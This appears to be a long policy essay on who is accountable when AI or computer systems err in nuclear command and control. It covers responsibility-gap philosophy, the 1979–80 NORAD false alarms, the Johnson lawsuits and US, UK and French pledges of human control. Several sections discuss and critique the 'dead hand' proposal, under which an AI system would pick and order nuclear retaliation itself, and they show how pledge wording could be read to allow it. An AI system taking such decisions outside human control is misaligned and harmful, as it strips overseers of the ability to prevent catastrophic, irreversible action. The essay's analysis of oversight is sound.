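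Nuclear weapons would probably fail Sparrow's test even without AI. He writes that weapons of mass destruction are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who is and is not killed.

### Accepting the blame in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but they think he missed a simple solution. A person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for the machines beforehand, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A president is an obvious candidate because the office already carries responsibility for any launch.

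If a president volunteered to take responsibility for the software, the public would know whom to hold responsible, but the president would have no more control over it. Sparrow objected that it is unfair to punish people for what they could not control, and volunteering only partly answers that objection. The promise may also be worthless. A general who accepts responsibility for a fleet of drones can expect an inquiry if they kill the wrong people, but a president who does so for a nuclear warning system may reasonably doubt that anyone would survive a nuclear war to hold one.

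### What counts as control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a human's presence in the loop is too weak a test of control. They propose two stricter conditions, tracking and tracing, and a system must satisfy both.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the morally relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so that its behaviour would have been different if those facts or reasons had been different. An example of failure is a program that learnt to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work very well, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A warning model trained on simulated attacks might likewise learn some quirk of the simulator instead of the signs of a real missile.

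Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. That person need not be present when the effects occur. Similarly, a drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely by the time of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

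Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a responsibility gap can open even when everyone means well. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders will allow for them. The commanders know that the decision is theirs but, for lack of training, overestimate the machine. Together they have the necessary knowledge, but no single person has all of it. This could plausibly happen in NC3, where secrecy and frequent changes of post already separate the people who build equipment from the people who use it.

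One proposed remedy is to do more checking beforehand. Pilots should check before a flight, or have others check for them, that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency, and designers have a duty to make such checks possible. By analogy, presidents should learn how the warning software fails before they have to rely on it. A president who declines a briefing on those failures has neglected something well within their control.

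Engineers can also change the surroundings instead of the machine. For example, self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists could have a separate lane. The equivalent in nuclear policy would be giving up the vulnerable silo missiles that create the time pressure.

Neither condition guarantees a good decision. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that such a commander has meaningful control over the weapon.

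### Blaming the nearest person

After an accident, people usually find somebody to blame, but they may blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the system instead of the person operating it.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off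 the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later found systemic problems and recommended better control-room design, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to blaming only them when others had designed the gauges, tolerated the faulty filters and cut corners on maintenance.

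The officer on duty during a false nuclear warning would be in a similar position, with a misleading screen and a few minutes to act. Elish's work is also a reason to be wary of official promises to keep a human in the loop, because a government could fulfill such a promise with someone who has little control over the decision but would still be blamed for it.

### What the law can reach

The state's responsibility is fairly clear in law. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces, even when they exceed their instructions. If an American missile strikes a country unlawfully, the United States is responsible, whether the mistake began with a person or an AI system. Compensation would be harder to get, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case between two states only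 if both have consented to its jurisdiction, and the victim state may have ceased to function. Taxpayers, who had no say in the launch, would pay any compensation.

Individual guilt is harder to establish. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some civil liability requires only a fairly simple form of causal control, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An AI system that reports a false attack could therefore give everyone who believed the report a defence. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact can excuse the accused if it means they lacked the intent the crime requires. A president who sincerely believed missiles were coming might well qualify. That would not settle whether the response was proportionate or its targets lawful, and the United States has not joined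 the court.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine punishes neglect, but only when a subordinate has committed a crime. Software cannot commit one, and an officer who honestly passed on its output probably hasn't either. Prosecutors might try to extend the doctrine to commanders who installed a system they should have known was unreliable, though this would amount to a new offence of reckless deployment.

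American courts would do little to hold a president or a contractor responsible. The Supreme Court ruled in *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) that nobody can sue a president for damages over official acts. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), it gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for exercising their core constitutional powers, and at least a presumption of immunity for their other official acts. Ordering the armed forces to fire is plainly an official act. Since *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor can also generally defeat a claim over a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. This defense closely resembles Sparrow's argument that a manufacturer who has admitted a weapon's limits passes responsibility to the buyer.

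Impeachment requires a majority in the House and two thirds of the Senate, and its only penalties are removal and a bar from future office. Congress and the courts might not survive a full nuclear exchange. They would matter much more after a smaller disaster, such as a single mistaken launch that the other side decided not to answer. The President's immunities would then be a greater obstacle to accountability than the destruction.

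### Refusing an order

Unlike a trial, the duty to refuse an unlawful order could prevent a launch. Military law generally presumes that orders are lawful, and officers who disobey do so at their own risk. The presumption does not apply when an order is manifestly unlawful, meaning that any person of ordinary sense would see it was criminal.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee discussed how this applies to nuclear weapons on 14 November 2017. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority*, no congressional committee had met on launch authority since 1976, and members of both parties were worried about President Trump's temperament and his language towards North Korea. Robert Kehler, the former STRATCOM commander, testified that a nuclear order, like any other military order, must be militarily necessary and proportionate and must distinguish combatants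 from civilians. Senator Ben Cardin asked whether the head of STRATCOM could refuse an order that failed those tests. Kehler said yes, though this would lead to a "very difficult conversation", according to PBS's *Ex general says nuclear launch order can be refused*.

Kehler was much less definite about what would happen after a refusal. The Hill's *Retired general says officers can refuse nuclear strike order, but process murky* reports that he said the process for deciding whether an order is illegal was unclear. The Durango Herald added that a refusal might lead the President to put a new general in charge. Kehler also told the senators that there had always been a human element at the core of nuclear command because orders must be legal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former STRATCOM Head Urges Caution on Changes to Nuclear Command and Control*. This is a better argument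 for keeping people in the launch chain than the usual appeals to human judgement, because it gives them the specific job of checking that orders are legal.

Later that month, The Intercept's *U.S. Generals Might Stop Trump From an Illegal Nuclear Strike* (2017) reported a similar vow by General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM. It also noted that many experts think *any* use of nuclear weapons would violate international law. If they are right, an officer's duty to refuse should cover every launch order, but STRATCOM's commanders do not understand it that way.

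The witnesses' reassurances mostly concerned a president who wants to strike first. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, said that the Constitution does not give the President "carte blanche" to take the country to war, but does allow the President to defend against a sudden attack or pre-empt an imminent one (Welna, 2017, *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Examines President's Ability To Order A Nuclear Strike*). Peter Feaver said that a president would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow the process (The Washington Times, 2017).

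In a false alarm, those people would have no reason to ask such questions. Everyone on the call would believe that missiles were already in the air, and the order would look like lawful self-defence. An officer might still object to a plan as disproportionate, for example if it would destroy cities. But the duty to refuse depends on officers knowing the facts, and in this case their information would be false.

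### Should a machine ever take the decision?

Some people would object to a machine launching nuclear weapons even if a court could always find someone to convict. The Holy See has argued in the debate on autonomous weapons that giving a machine control over life and death is wrong in principle, however advanced the machine is. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser have argued that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a set of rules, and that machines cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, responds to both them and Sparrow, arguing that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

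Respect for the victims is another possible ground. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argued that using autonomous weapons fails to show respect for enemy combatants, or even shows disrespect. A response in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), maintained that widely accepted weapons are no different in this regard. The response is convincing about nuclear weapons, since it is hard to see how a president's order would make burning a city respectful.

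A better reason to insist on a moral agent is that a person can decline to fire even when all the facts seem to justify it. If a real attack has begun, a president may decide that killing millions of people in return would achieve nothing. An automatic system would carry out a choice that other people made years earlier, when they could not have known the circumstances.

The strongest reply is that people make mistakes, and a more accurate machine could save lives. Suppose, for illustration, that human teams would wrongly confirm an attack once in 1,000 years, and a machine would do so once in 2,000 years. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one false confirmation falls from about 5% to about 2.5%. With so many lives at stake, it would be hard to justify the higher risk merely because a human would be making the mistake.

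However, nobody has figures like these. Even if a machine were better at judging whether missiles are on their way, that would be a reason to let it inform the decision, but it would not follow that the machine should decide how to respond. A government could even restrict the software to identifying warnings that may be false, so that its output could count against a launch but never for one. This would reduce the danger from false alarms but make it somewhat harder to respond to a real attack.

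### A false alarm, person by person

In a hypothetical case, a contractor has built a model that fuses satellite and radar data. Sunlight reflects off high cloud just as a radar develops a software fault. The model has never processed this combination before, and it falsely reports a Russian missile attack with "98% confidence". The warning officer passes the report on, the commander endorses it, and the President, with six minutes to decide, orders the land-based missiles to launch.

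| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed | Who could call them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the model was trained, and where it performed poorly | The design, the alarm threshold and the wording on the screen | The Defense Department under the contract; Congress; courts, subject to the contractor defence |
| Tester | Which conditions the tests had covered and which they had missed | The range of tests, and the advice on whether to accept the model | Superiors, inspectors general and Congress |
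| Warning officer | The figure on the screen, and whatever training had taught about its limits | Could question the report or look for outside evidence, but only for a minute or two | The chain of command, up to a court martial |
| Commander | The officer's report that morning; the test results, if they had asked for them | Whether to install the model, how to train crews, and how much confidence to express to the President | The President, who can dismiss them; Congress; a court martial |
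| President | That senior officers believed an attack was under way, but little about why | Could wait; could have changed the policy on launching under attack, or learnt the model's weaknesses beforehand | Voters, and Congress through impeachment; hardly any court |

The "98% confidence" shows how unevenly the important knowledge is spread. Suppose the figure measures only how closely the data resemble simulated attacks. Suppose too that the model detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is genuine:

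(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

In a severe crisis, with a one in 1,000 chance of attack that day, the same alarm would be genuine about 91% of the time. The President therefore needs to know both the false alarm rate and the chance of an attack that day, and the screen shows neither. The vendor and the tester can estimate the false alarm rate, but the chance of an attack is a political and intelligence judgement that they are in no position to make.

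Blame then depends on what each party disclosed. If the vendor concealed poor results, it deserves most of the blame. If the vendor disclosed them and the tester approved the model anyway, much of the responsibility moves to the tester and to the commander who accepted the model. The warning officer had the least power to change anything but was closest to the error, so this officer is the most likely to become Elish's crumple zone.

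The President cannot simply blame the software. Launching under attack is optional, and the President is responsible for choosing it over waiting for an explosion. The President had only six minutes to decide, and the staff was unanimous. Those are mitigating circumstances, but much less so if the President had earlier turned down the chance to learn how the system worked.

The commander is the person most likely to satisfy the tracing condition, because they are senior enough to demand the test results and keep the model out of service. Before the model enters service, a government could require the commander to state in writing that they understand how it fails and accept responsibility for relying on it. This would be fairer than the blank cheque that Champagne and Tonkens propose, provided the commander was free to refuse.

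## How did American institutions respond to earlier computer errors in nuclear warning?

Computers in the American warning network have falsely reported attacks, and Congress, government auditors and the courts each had to decide how to respond. The best-documented cases are the false alarms of 9 November 1979 and of 3 and 6 June 1980. They involved conventional computers, not AI, but they give a fair idea of who is held accountable when a machine misreports an attack.

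At the time, most warning data went first to NORAD, which analysed them and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon command centre; and a reserve centre in Maryland. Odd readings were common. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 1,544 routine conferences among duty officers in 1979, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. If a threat seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step, a missile attack conference, would bring in the President, but nobody had ever called one.

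### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed what looked like a full-scale Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes an unmistakable pattern of missiles heading for command centres, bombers and silos. Ten interceptors took off from three bases in the United States and Canada, and missile bases went on low-level alert. According to *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* (Gulf News), officials dismissed the warning after six minutes because satellite data had not confirmed it. By then the President's airborne command post had also taken off without him.

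Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, told a more frightening version that he had heard from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. In this version, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the President when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the account of NORAD's officers, who said they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. Gates's version may include details from another night. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that on 3 October Odom took a call at four in the morning about a missile supposedly fired from a submarine off Oregon.

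Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that a NORAD staff member had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many accounts still repeat this. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls that story a distortion. NORAD was using its live computers to run test software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the regular warning display. Investigators could not reproduce the failure. Four months later, General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. By then, newspapers had already blamed the unnamed staff member, much as Elish would have predicted.

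The accident also had a budgetary cause. NORAD had recognised the danger of testing on the live system and asked for a separate computer, but the request failed for "lack of funds".

### The faulty circuit of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later many more. SAC rang NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines, so they could escape if the attack was real. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles as well. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a secret memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, gives the false counts as 200 and then 2,020. Twelve minutes after the first false reading, the Pentagon's screens showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 that had supposedly already landed.

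Officers at every post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. AI that combined the data into one assessment could remove the last two signs of error.

The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference automatically activated the Pacific Command's airborne command post. The plane took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

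Three days later, false missiles appeared again and SAC's crews started their engines, in an alert that lasted 17 minutes. Hart and Goldwater explain that NORAD had run its computers as they had been on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault. Brown left this out when he wrote to Carter the next day, and told him that a program installed to catch the error had failed. Both accounts may be true. The senators' version is more embarrassing for the Air Force, because it means that a test on a live warning system had put forces on alert for the second time in seven months.

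Engineers traced the June alarms to a device that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD checked its lines by constantly sending messages to the other posts in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent integrated circuit failed and replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD was responsible for judging the warning, but its own screens received their data by another route and did not show the false numbers it was sending.

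Some doubt remained even about this. In a July memo, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark on the memo.

### Repairs and their limits

The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate on 20 June 1980, and they reported in October. Hart, who had already questioned NORAD's officers about the November alarm, returned to NORAD, and committee staff visited SAC. The senators concluded that the country had come nowhere near nuclear war, because people had correctly assessed the computers' erroneous data. They were less comfortable about the "air of confusion" that followed, and wondered whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack immediately after a burst of false data.

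Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) were more alarmed. They wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". Four years later, the GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators are right that several more steps, all under human control, were needed before bombers with running engines could attack, but their reassurance covers only the American side. When journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and respond in kind, an official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good. Three years later, in 1983, the Soviet warning system produced the false alarm that Petrov dismissed.

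The military responded quickly and sensibly. NORAD installed a screen showing what it sent to the other posts, and stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers. The command posts also kept a voice line open so that they could identify false displays together. The Air Force built a separate test centre for $16 million, although it had earlier found no money for a separate test computer. The GAO judged that the November and June failures had been preventable and that these changes should stop them from recurring.

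The two inquiries disagreed about the deeper cause. Hart and Goldwater complained that the military had to buy warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers, so an upgrade typically took five to seven years, and they wanted an exemption. The GAO found no evidence that these rules had caused either the false alarms or the long delays in NORAD's computer programme. The GAO had a political reason to look closely, because Jack Brooks, the House chairman who asked for its review, had sponsored the procurement law, but its evidence is still stronger than Hart and Goldwater's. Buying the system took a normal 34 months, and the delays came afterwards, while NORAD and its contractors were trying to make it work. The auditors blamed divided management and an order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to use standard computers that could not do the job. Eight contractors and four Air Force contract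 offices shared the programme, and only one of those offices was at NORAD.

The GAO had reported much of this in 1978, before any of these alarms, and continued to report it afterwards. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that after almost eight years, no phase of five modernisation programmes was in operation. *Costs to Modernize NORAD's Computer System Significantly Understated*, a later GAO review, reported that the Defense Department had still not appointed "a single accountable manager for the total system". The GAO also found that the cost was at least $360 million higher than Congress had been told. Congressional oversight could get a specific fault repaired within months, but a decade of audits did not lead the Defense Department to put one person in charge of the whole system.

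Nobody seems to have been punished for the computer errors. Hart and Goldwater blamed no one and recommended no punishment. The GAO blamed procedures, software and management structures. The declassified papers described by the National Security Archive mention no dismissal or court martial, though an unpublished reprimand is possible. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that defence officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or someone who used the wrong tape, because this spared them admitting that the organisation had failed. The strongest case for holding an individual responsible might have been against whoever refused to fund a test computer, but the published accounts do not name that person.

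### Leaving the President out of a missile defence

Senators could also question officials about a system before anyone had built it. In April 1984, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard evidence on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, popularly known as Star Wars. The best time to destroy a missile is the first few minutes of flight, before it releases its warheads. The witnesses included George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, and Robert Cooper, who ran the Pentagon's advanced research agency. They conceded that the White House might have no time to decide whether to fire, and that a computer might have to decide instead.

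Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anybody had told the President he was out of the decision. Keyworth said he certainly hadn't. Joseph Biden, then a senator, pressed the panel on whether an error might provoke a real Soviet attack, and began to describe a case in which the President himself made a mistake. Cooper interrupted to say that technology might make such a mistake impossible. Biden replied that Cooper had just convinced him Cooper should not be running the programme.

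The officials' answer had some merit, because a defensive laser that fires by mistake is much less dangerous than a nuclear missile that does. Congress still acted on the senators' objection. The defence authorisation act of December 1987 barred federal agencies from supporting command systems that would let such a defence fire on missiles in early flight without an "affirmative human decision" at an appropriate level. The weapons had not yet been built, so the restriction placed little burden on the armed forces at the time.

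### Clifford Johnson's lawsuits

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger over launch on warning. His complaint defined this as any set of procedures under which the United States might fire nuclear missiles in response to an electronic warning, before it had conclusive confirmation that hostilities had begun. He attached Hart and Goldwater's findings to show that such warnings could be false.

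A district judge dismissed the case in July 1984, and Johnson appealed. The transcript of the hearing, the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), sets out two constitutional claims:

1. Only Congress can declare war. If the United States fired on a false warning in peacetime, it would start a nuclear war that Congress had not declared.
2. The Constitution gives the President the power to wage war and expects the President to use judgement. A President who lets a computer decide has unlawfully given that power away.

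Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, accepted that congressional approval could fix the first problem, but not the second. She asked only for a declaration that the policy was unconstitutional, and left missile defences out of the claim.

John Penrose, for the government, told the judges that they did not have to decide whether launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the Supreme Court's pro-slavery ruling of 1857. He relied on the political question doctrine, under which courts stay out of matters that the Constitution assigns to Congress or the President. He added that Congress must have approved of any such capability, since it was paying for it.

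The judges questioned Penrose more sharply than the result suggests. One answered that appropriating money does not count as congressional approval, which matters for any technology that Congress funds without debating it. When Penrose called a nuclear launch a military action limited in time, a judge replied that it would be "very limited in time for everyone". But the judges also doubted Johnson's case. One asked whether a President in 1940 would have had to convene Congress before sending up interceptors against enemy bombers, and suggested that the ability to respond quickly might deter an attack.

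Brisson had the most trouble with the facts. When a judge asked whether the capability existed, she said it did, then agreed that the government had not implemented it, and then said the complaint might need amending. The district judge had dismissed the case because he found the issues too political for a court. In November 1985, the appeals court upheld the dismissal because there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted a launch-on-warning policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985). In 1988, the same court ruled on another challenge to launch on warning, in an opinion by Judge Beezer, and again left the policy in place.

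Johnson's second claim would have been hard to sustain even with better evidence, because an American launch still required the President's order. The claim would be even harder to make against AI that only advises a president, since the government could answer that a human had made the decision.

### What secrecy hid

Brown was much more worried in private than the government was in public. In his memo of 7 June 1980, he told Carter that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers and called the situation "very serious". He promised to be "brutally honest internally" but wanted to make the repairs with "a minimum of publicity". Six days later, *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) suggested answers for Carter to give to the press. They included an assurance, which nobody could have known to be true, that human safeguards would catch all false alerts "no matter how they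 are generated".

The public did not hear about every error, and some of what it heard was wrong. In November 1979, sources told the New York Times that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top officials, which was misleading if Gates's account is even roughly right. The incident also alarmed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who complained to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote privately that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. On 28 May 1980, another false alarm showed 2,020 missiles on SAC's screens for six seconds, but the public did not learn of it until 2012.

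Congress coped with secrecy better than the courts did. News of the November and June alarms leaked within days, and senators could then get classified briefings, but they depended on what officers chose to tell them. When Hart visited NORAD after the November alarm, his briefers reported that they had avoided discussing how NORAD's computers related to the military's wider command system, a subject on which the GAO had been critical. Before June 1980, NORAD had also kept no records of false data caused by equipment faults, and it could tell the senators only that this happened perhaps two or three times a year.

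Johnson had no classified briefings, but some of the evidence he needed did exist. A memo published by the National Security Archive (2019) shows that by the autumn of 1979 the secret war plan included an option to launch under attack. In the memo, Odom objected to the option and said the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack. The memo might not have won Johnson his case, because a president could decline the option. But the option comes close to Johnson's definition of launch on warning, and the judges who found no evidence of a policy in 1985 would at least have had to explain why the memo did not count.

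## What have the United States, Britain and France promised, and what do the words require?

In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin, who both taught nuclear strategy to Air Force officers, argued for an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response and order it. They feared that a president might run out of time to respond, the same fear that lay behind the option to launch under attack. The Pentagon's head of AI rejected the idea, and over the next few years the United States, Britain and France promised in writing to keep humans in control. The promises are worded similarly, but some cover only the final decision, while others also cover the information a president receives beforehand.

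### The proposal to automate retaliation

In Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, Lowther and McGiffin warned that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. They also warned that low-flying cruise missiles might escape radar and destroy parts of NC3 before the main attack.

They considered three other options before turning to AI. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, for example by moving missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first if intelligence showed an attack was coming, an option they called antithetical to American values. Or it could station missiles near its rivals' borders, so that those rivals faced the same shortage of time and might agree to negotiate.

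Under the fourth option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Software would then assess the attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that this went well beyond Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, because the American system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the threat.

They were less confident than their title suggests. They accepted that AI cannot learn nuclear war through repetition, the way a program learns Go, and that AI that only assisted people would relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". They also wrote that their main concern was the shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the country chose. These concessions weaken their case for AI, especially because a country whose forces can survive a first strike has little need for it.

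The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) described Lowther and McGiffin's plan as giving AI control over the launch button. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) wrote that they had not expected so much "mostly critical" interest and had chosen a provocative title to draw readers to a neglected subject. Five years later, they still held their view. In War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, they pointed to China's nuclear expansion and Russia's nuclear threats, though they now described their system as a partial answer.

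The Pentagon's best-known reply came in September 2019 from Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He told a conference that nobody in the department was keener on AI than he was, but that he drew the line at nuclear command and control. He had read the article and disagreed with the claim in its title. Shanahan was referring to the decision to launch, which he regarded as the ultimate human decision. His remarks were not formal policy, and they left open how much AI could do before that decision.

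### The words each government chose

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm as formal policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association. The commission wanted the American statement to appear in the next Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy. It also wanted the United States to discuss with Russia and China how AI might affect a crisis.

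Britain was the first of the three to make a promise. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, the government promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems. The word "political" means that control must rest with someone who answers to Parliament and voters, not just any human being. But the government explicitly allowed for AI in the systems around the weapons, and did not promise that a person would check the information the prime minister received from them.

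The three governments made a broader promise that summer in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a joint working paper for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They undertook to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons, and described this as long-standing policy. France still relies on this text, and cited it in its report to the 2026 review conference under a heading about control over nuclear weapons.

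In October 2022, the Biden administration made a stricter promise in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. It said that "in all cases" it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. This goes well beyond the commission's recommendation, which concerned only who may authorise a strike.

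The passage around that promise also serves as a reply to Lowther and McGiffin. The administration said that American forces could withstand an initial attack, that it did not rely on launching under attack, and that in the most plausible scenarios there would be time for full deliberation. On this account, the United States does not need a machine to save minutes. But the administration kept the ability to launch under attack and rejected further steps to lower the missiles' alert level, so a president could still face the short deadline in the scenarios it considered less plausible.

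In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower statement, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Such a joint statement was unusual for the two governments, but it does not cover how either leader would learn of an attack or how an order would reach the forces.

In May 2026, the Trump administration told the NPT conference in its national report that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the President's decisions. Before then, it was unclear whether the administration would keep the American promise of 2022. In March, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he planned no new posture review, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* reported. He praised the first Trump administration's policy on when it might use nuclear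 weapons, which predated the promise.

The 2026 wording leaves out "all actions critical to". This might broaden the promise, since it no longer excludes actions that officials regard as minor. The change might also weaken the promise, because having one person somewhere in the process could now be enough to meet it. Or an editor may just have shortened a long sentence. No one can tell which unless the administration explains how it applies the words.

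The Pentagon has since begun a less formal Nuclear Strategy Review, led by Colby and Admiral Correll of STRATCOM. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that the review will put more emphasis on limited nuclear strikes in regional crises, and that the Pentagon must report to Congress before new guidance on using the weapons takes effect. Officials have said that the conditions for nuclear use will not change. The published accounts concentrate on weapons and strategy, but a shift towards limited strikes would make the promise about informing decisions more important. A president choosing a small strike needs current information about the target and a judgement of how the enemy will react, and commanders already want AI to help with such work.

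After Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, where they could discuss the 2024 sentence. The dialogue will be valuable for nuclear command only if they agree on something more precise than that sentence.

### Informing, making and executing

Readers can compare these texts by asking whether each one requires human control in informing, making and executing the decision.

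| Text | Informing the decision | Making it | Executing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commission's proposed wording, 2021 | No | Yes | No |
| UK Defence AI Strategy, June 2022 | No | Yes, and the control must be political | Probably, since it covers control of the weapons "at all times" |
| Joint working paper, August 2022 | Yes, for "critical" actions | Assumed | Yes, for "critical" actions |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Yes, for "critical" actions | Assumed, since the President decides | Yes, for "critical" actions |
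| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| US national report, May 2026 | Yes | Assumed, since the President decides | Yes |

The broader texts promise human control over the actions before and after a decision, but they only assume that a human makes the decision itself. That assumption is safe enough in the American documents, which refer to decisions by the President. The joint paper refers to "sovereign decisions", which in theory could include a decision that a state had handed to a machine. It would be perverse to read the paper that way, but the three governments could easily have ruled out that reading by adding a few words.

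Lowther and McGiffin's system shows why the differences matter. Neither the Biden and Xi sentence nor the commission's wording specifies *when* the human must decide, so the system's defenders could argue that it satisfies both. They could say that the software would only apply responses the president had chosen in advance, and that a human would therefore have authorised the strikes, perhaps years earlier. Most people would call this argument a trick, and the commission certainly did not intend to allow such a system. The British promise is harder to evade because it requires control "at all times". The posture review rules the system out most clearly, because software would assess the attack and direct the forces with no human in the loop for either task.

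The distinction also matters for much more modest systems. Suppose STRATCOM installs a model that analyzes satellite and radar data. The model reports an attack directly to the President's conference, with three suggested responses, and no warning officer has to approve the report. The President reads the screen, consults advisers who have seen the same screen, picks a response and reads out the code. The President could have refused, which would have prevented a launch.

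This design satisfies the 2024 promise of "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and American officials could truthfully tell Beijing so. But it breaches the 2022 posture review, because the machine made the judgement that missiles were coming, which is about as critical to informing the President as anything could be, and passed it on without a person's authorisation.

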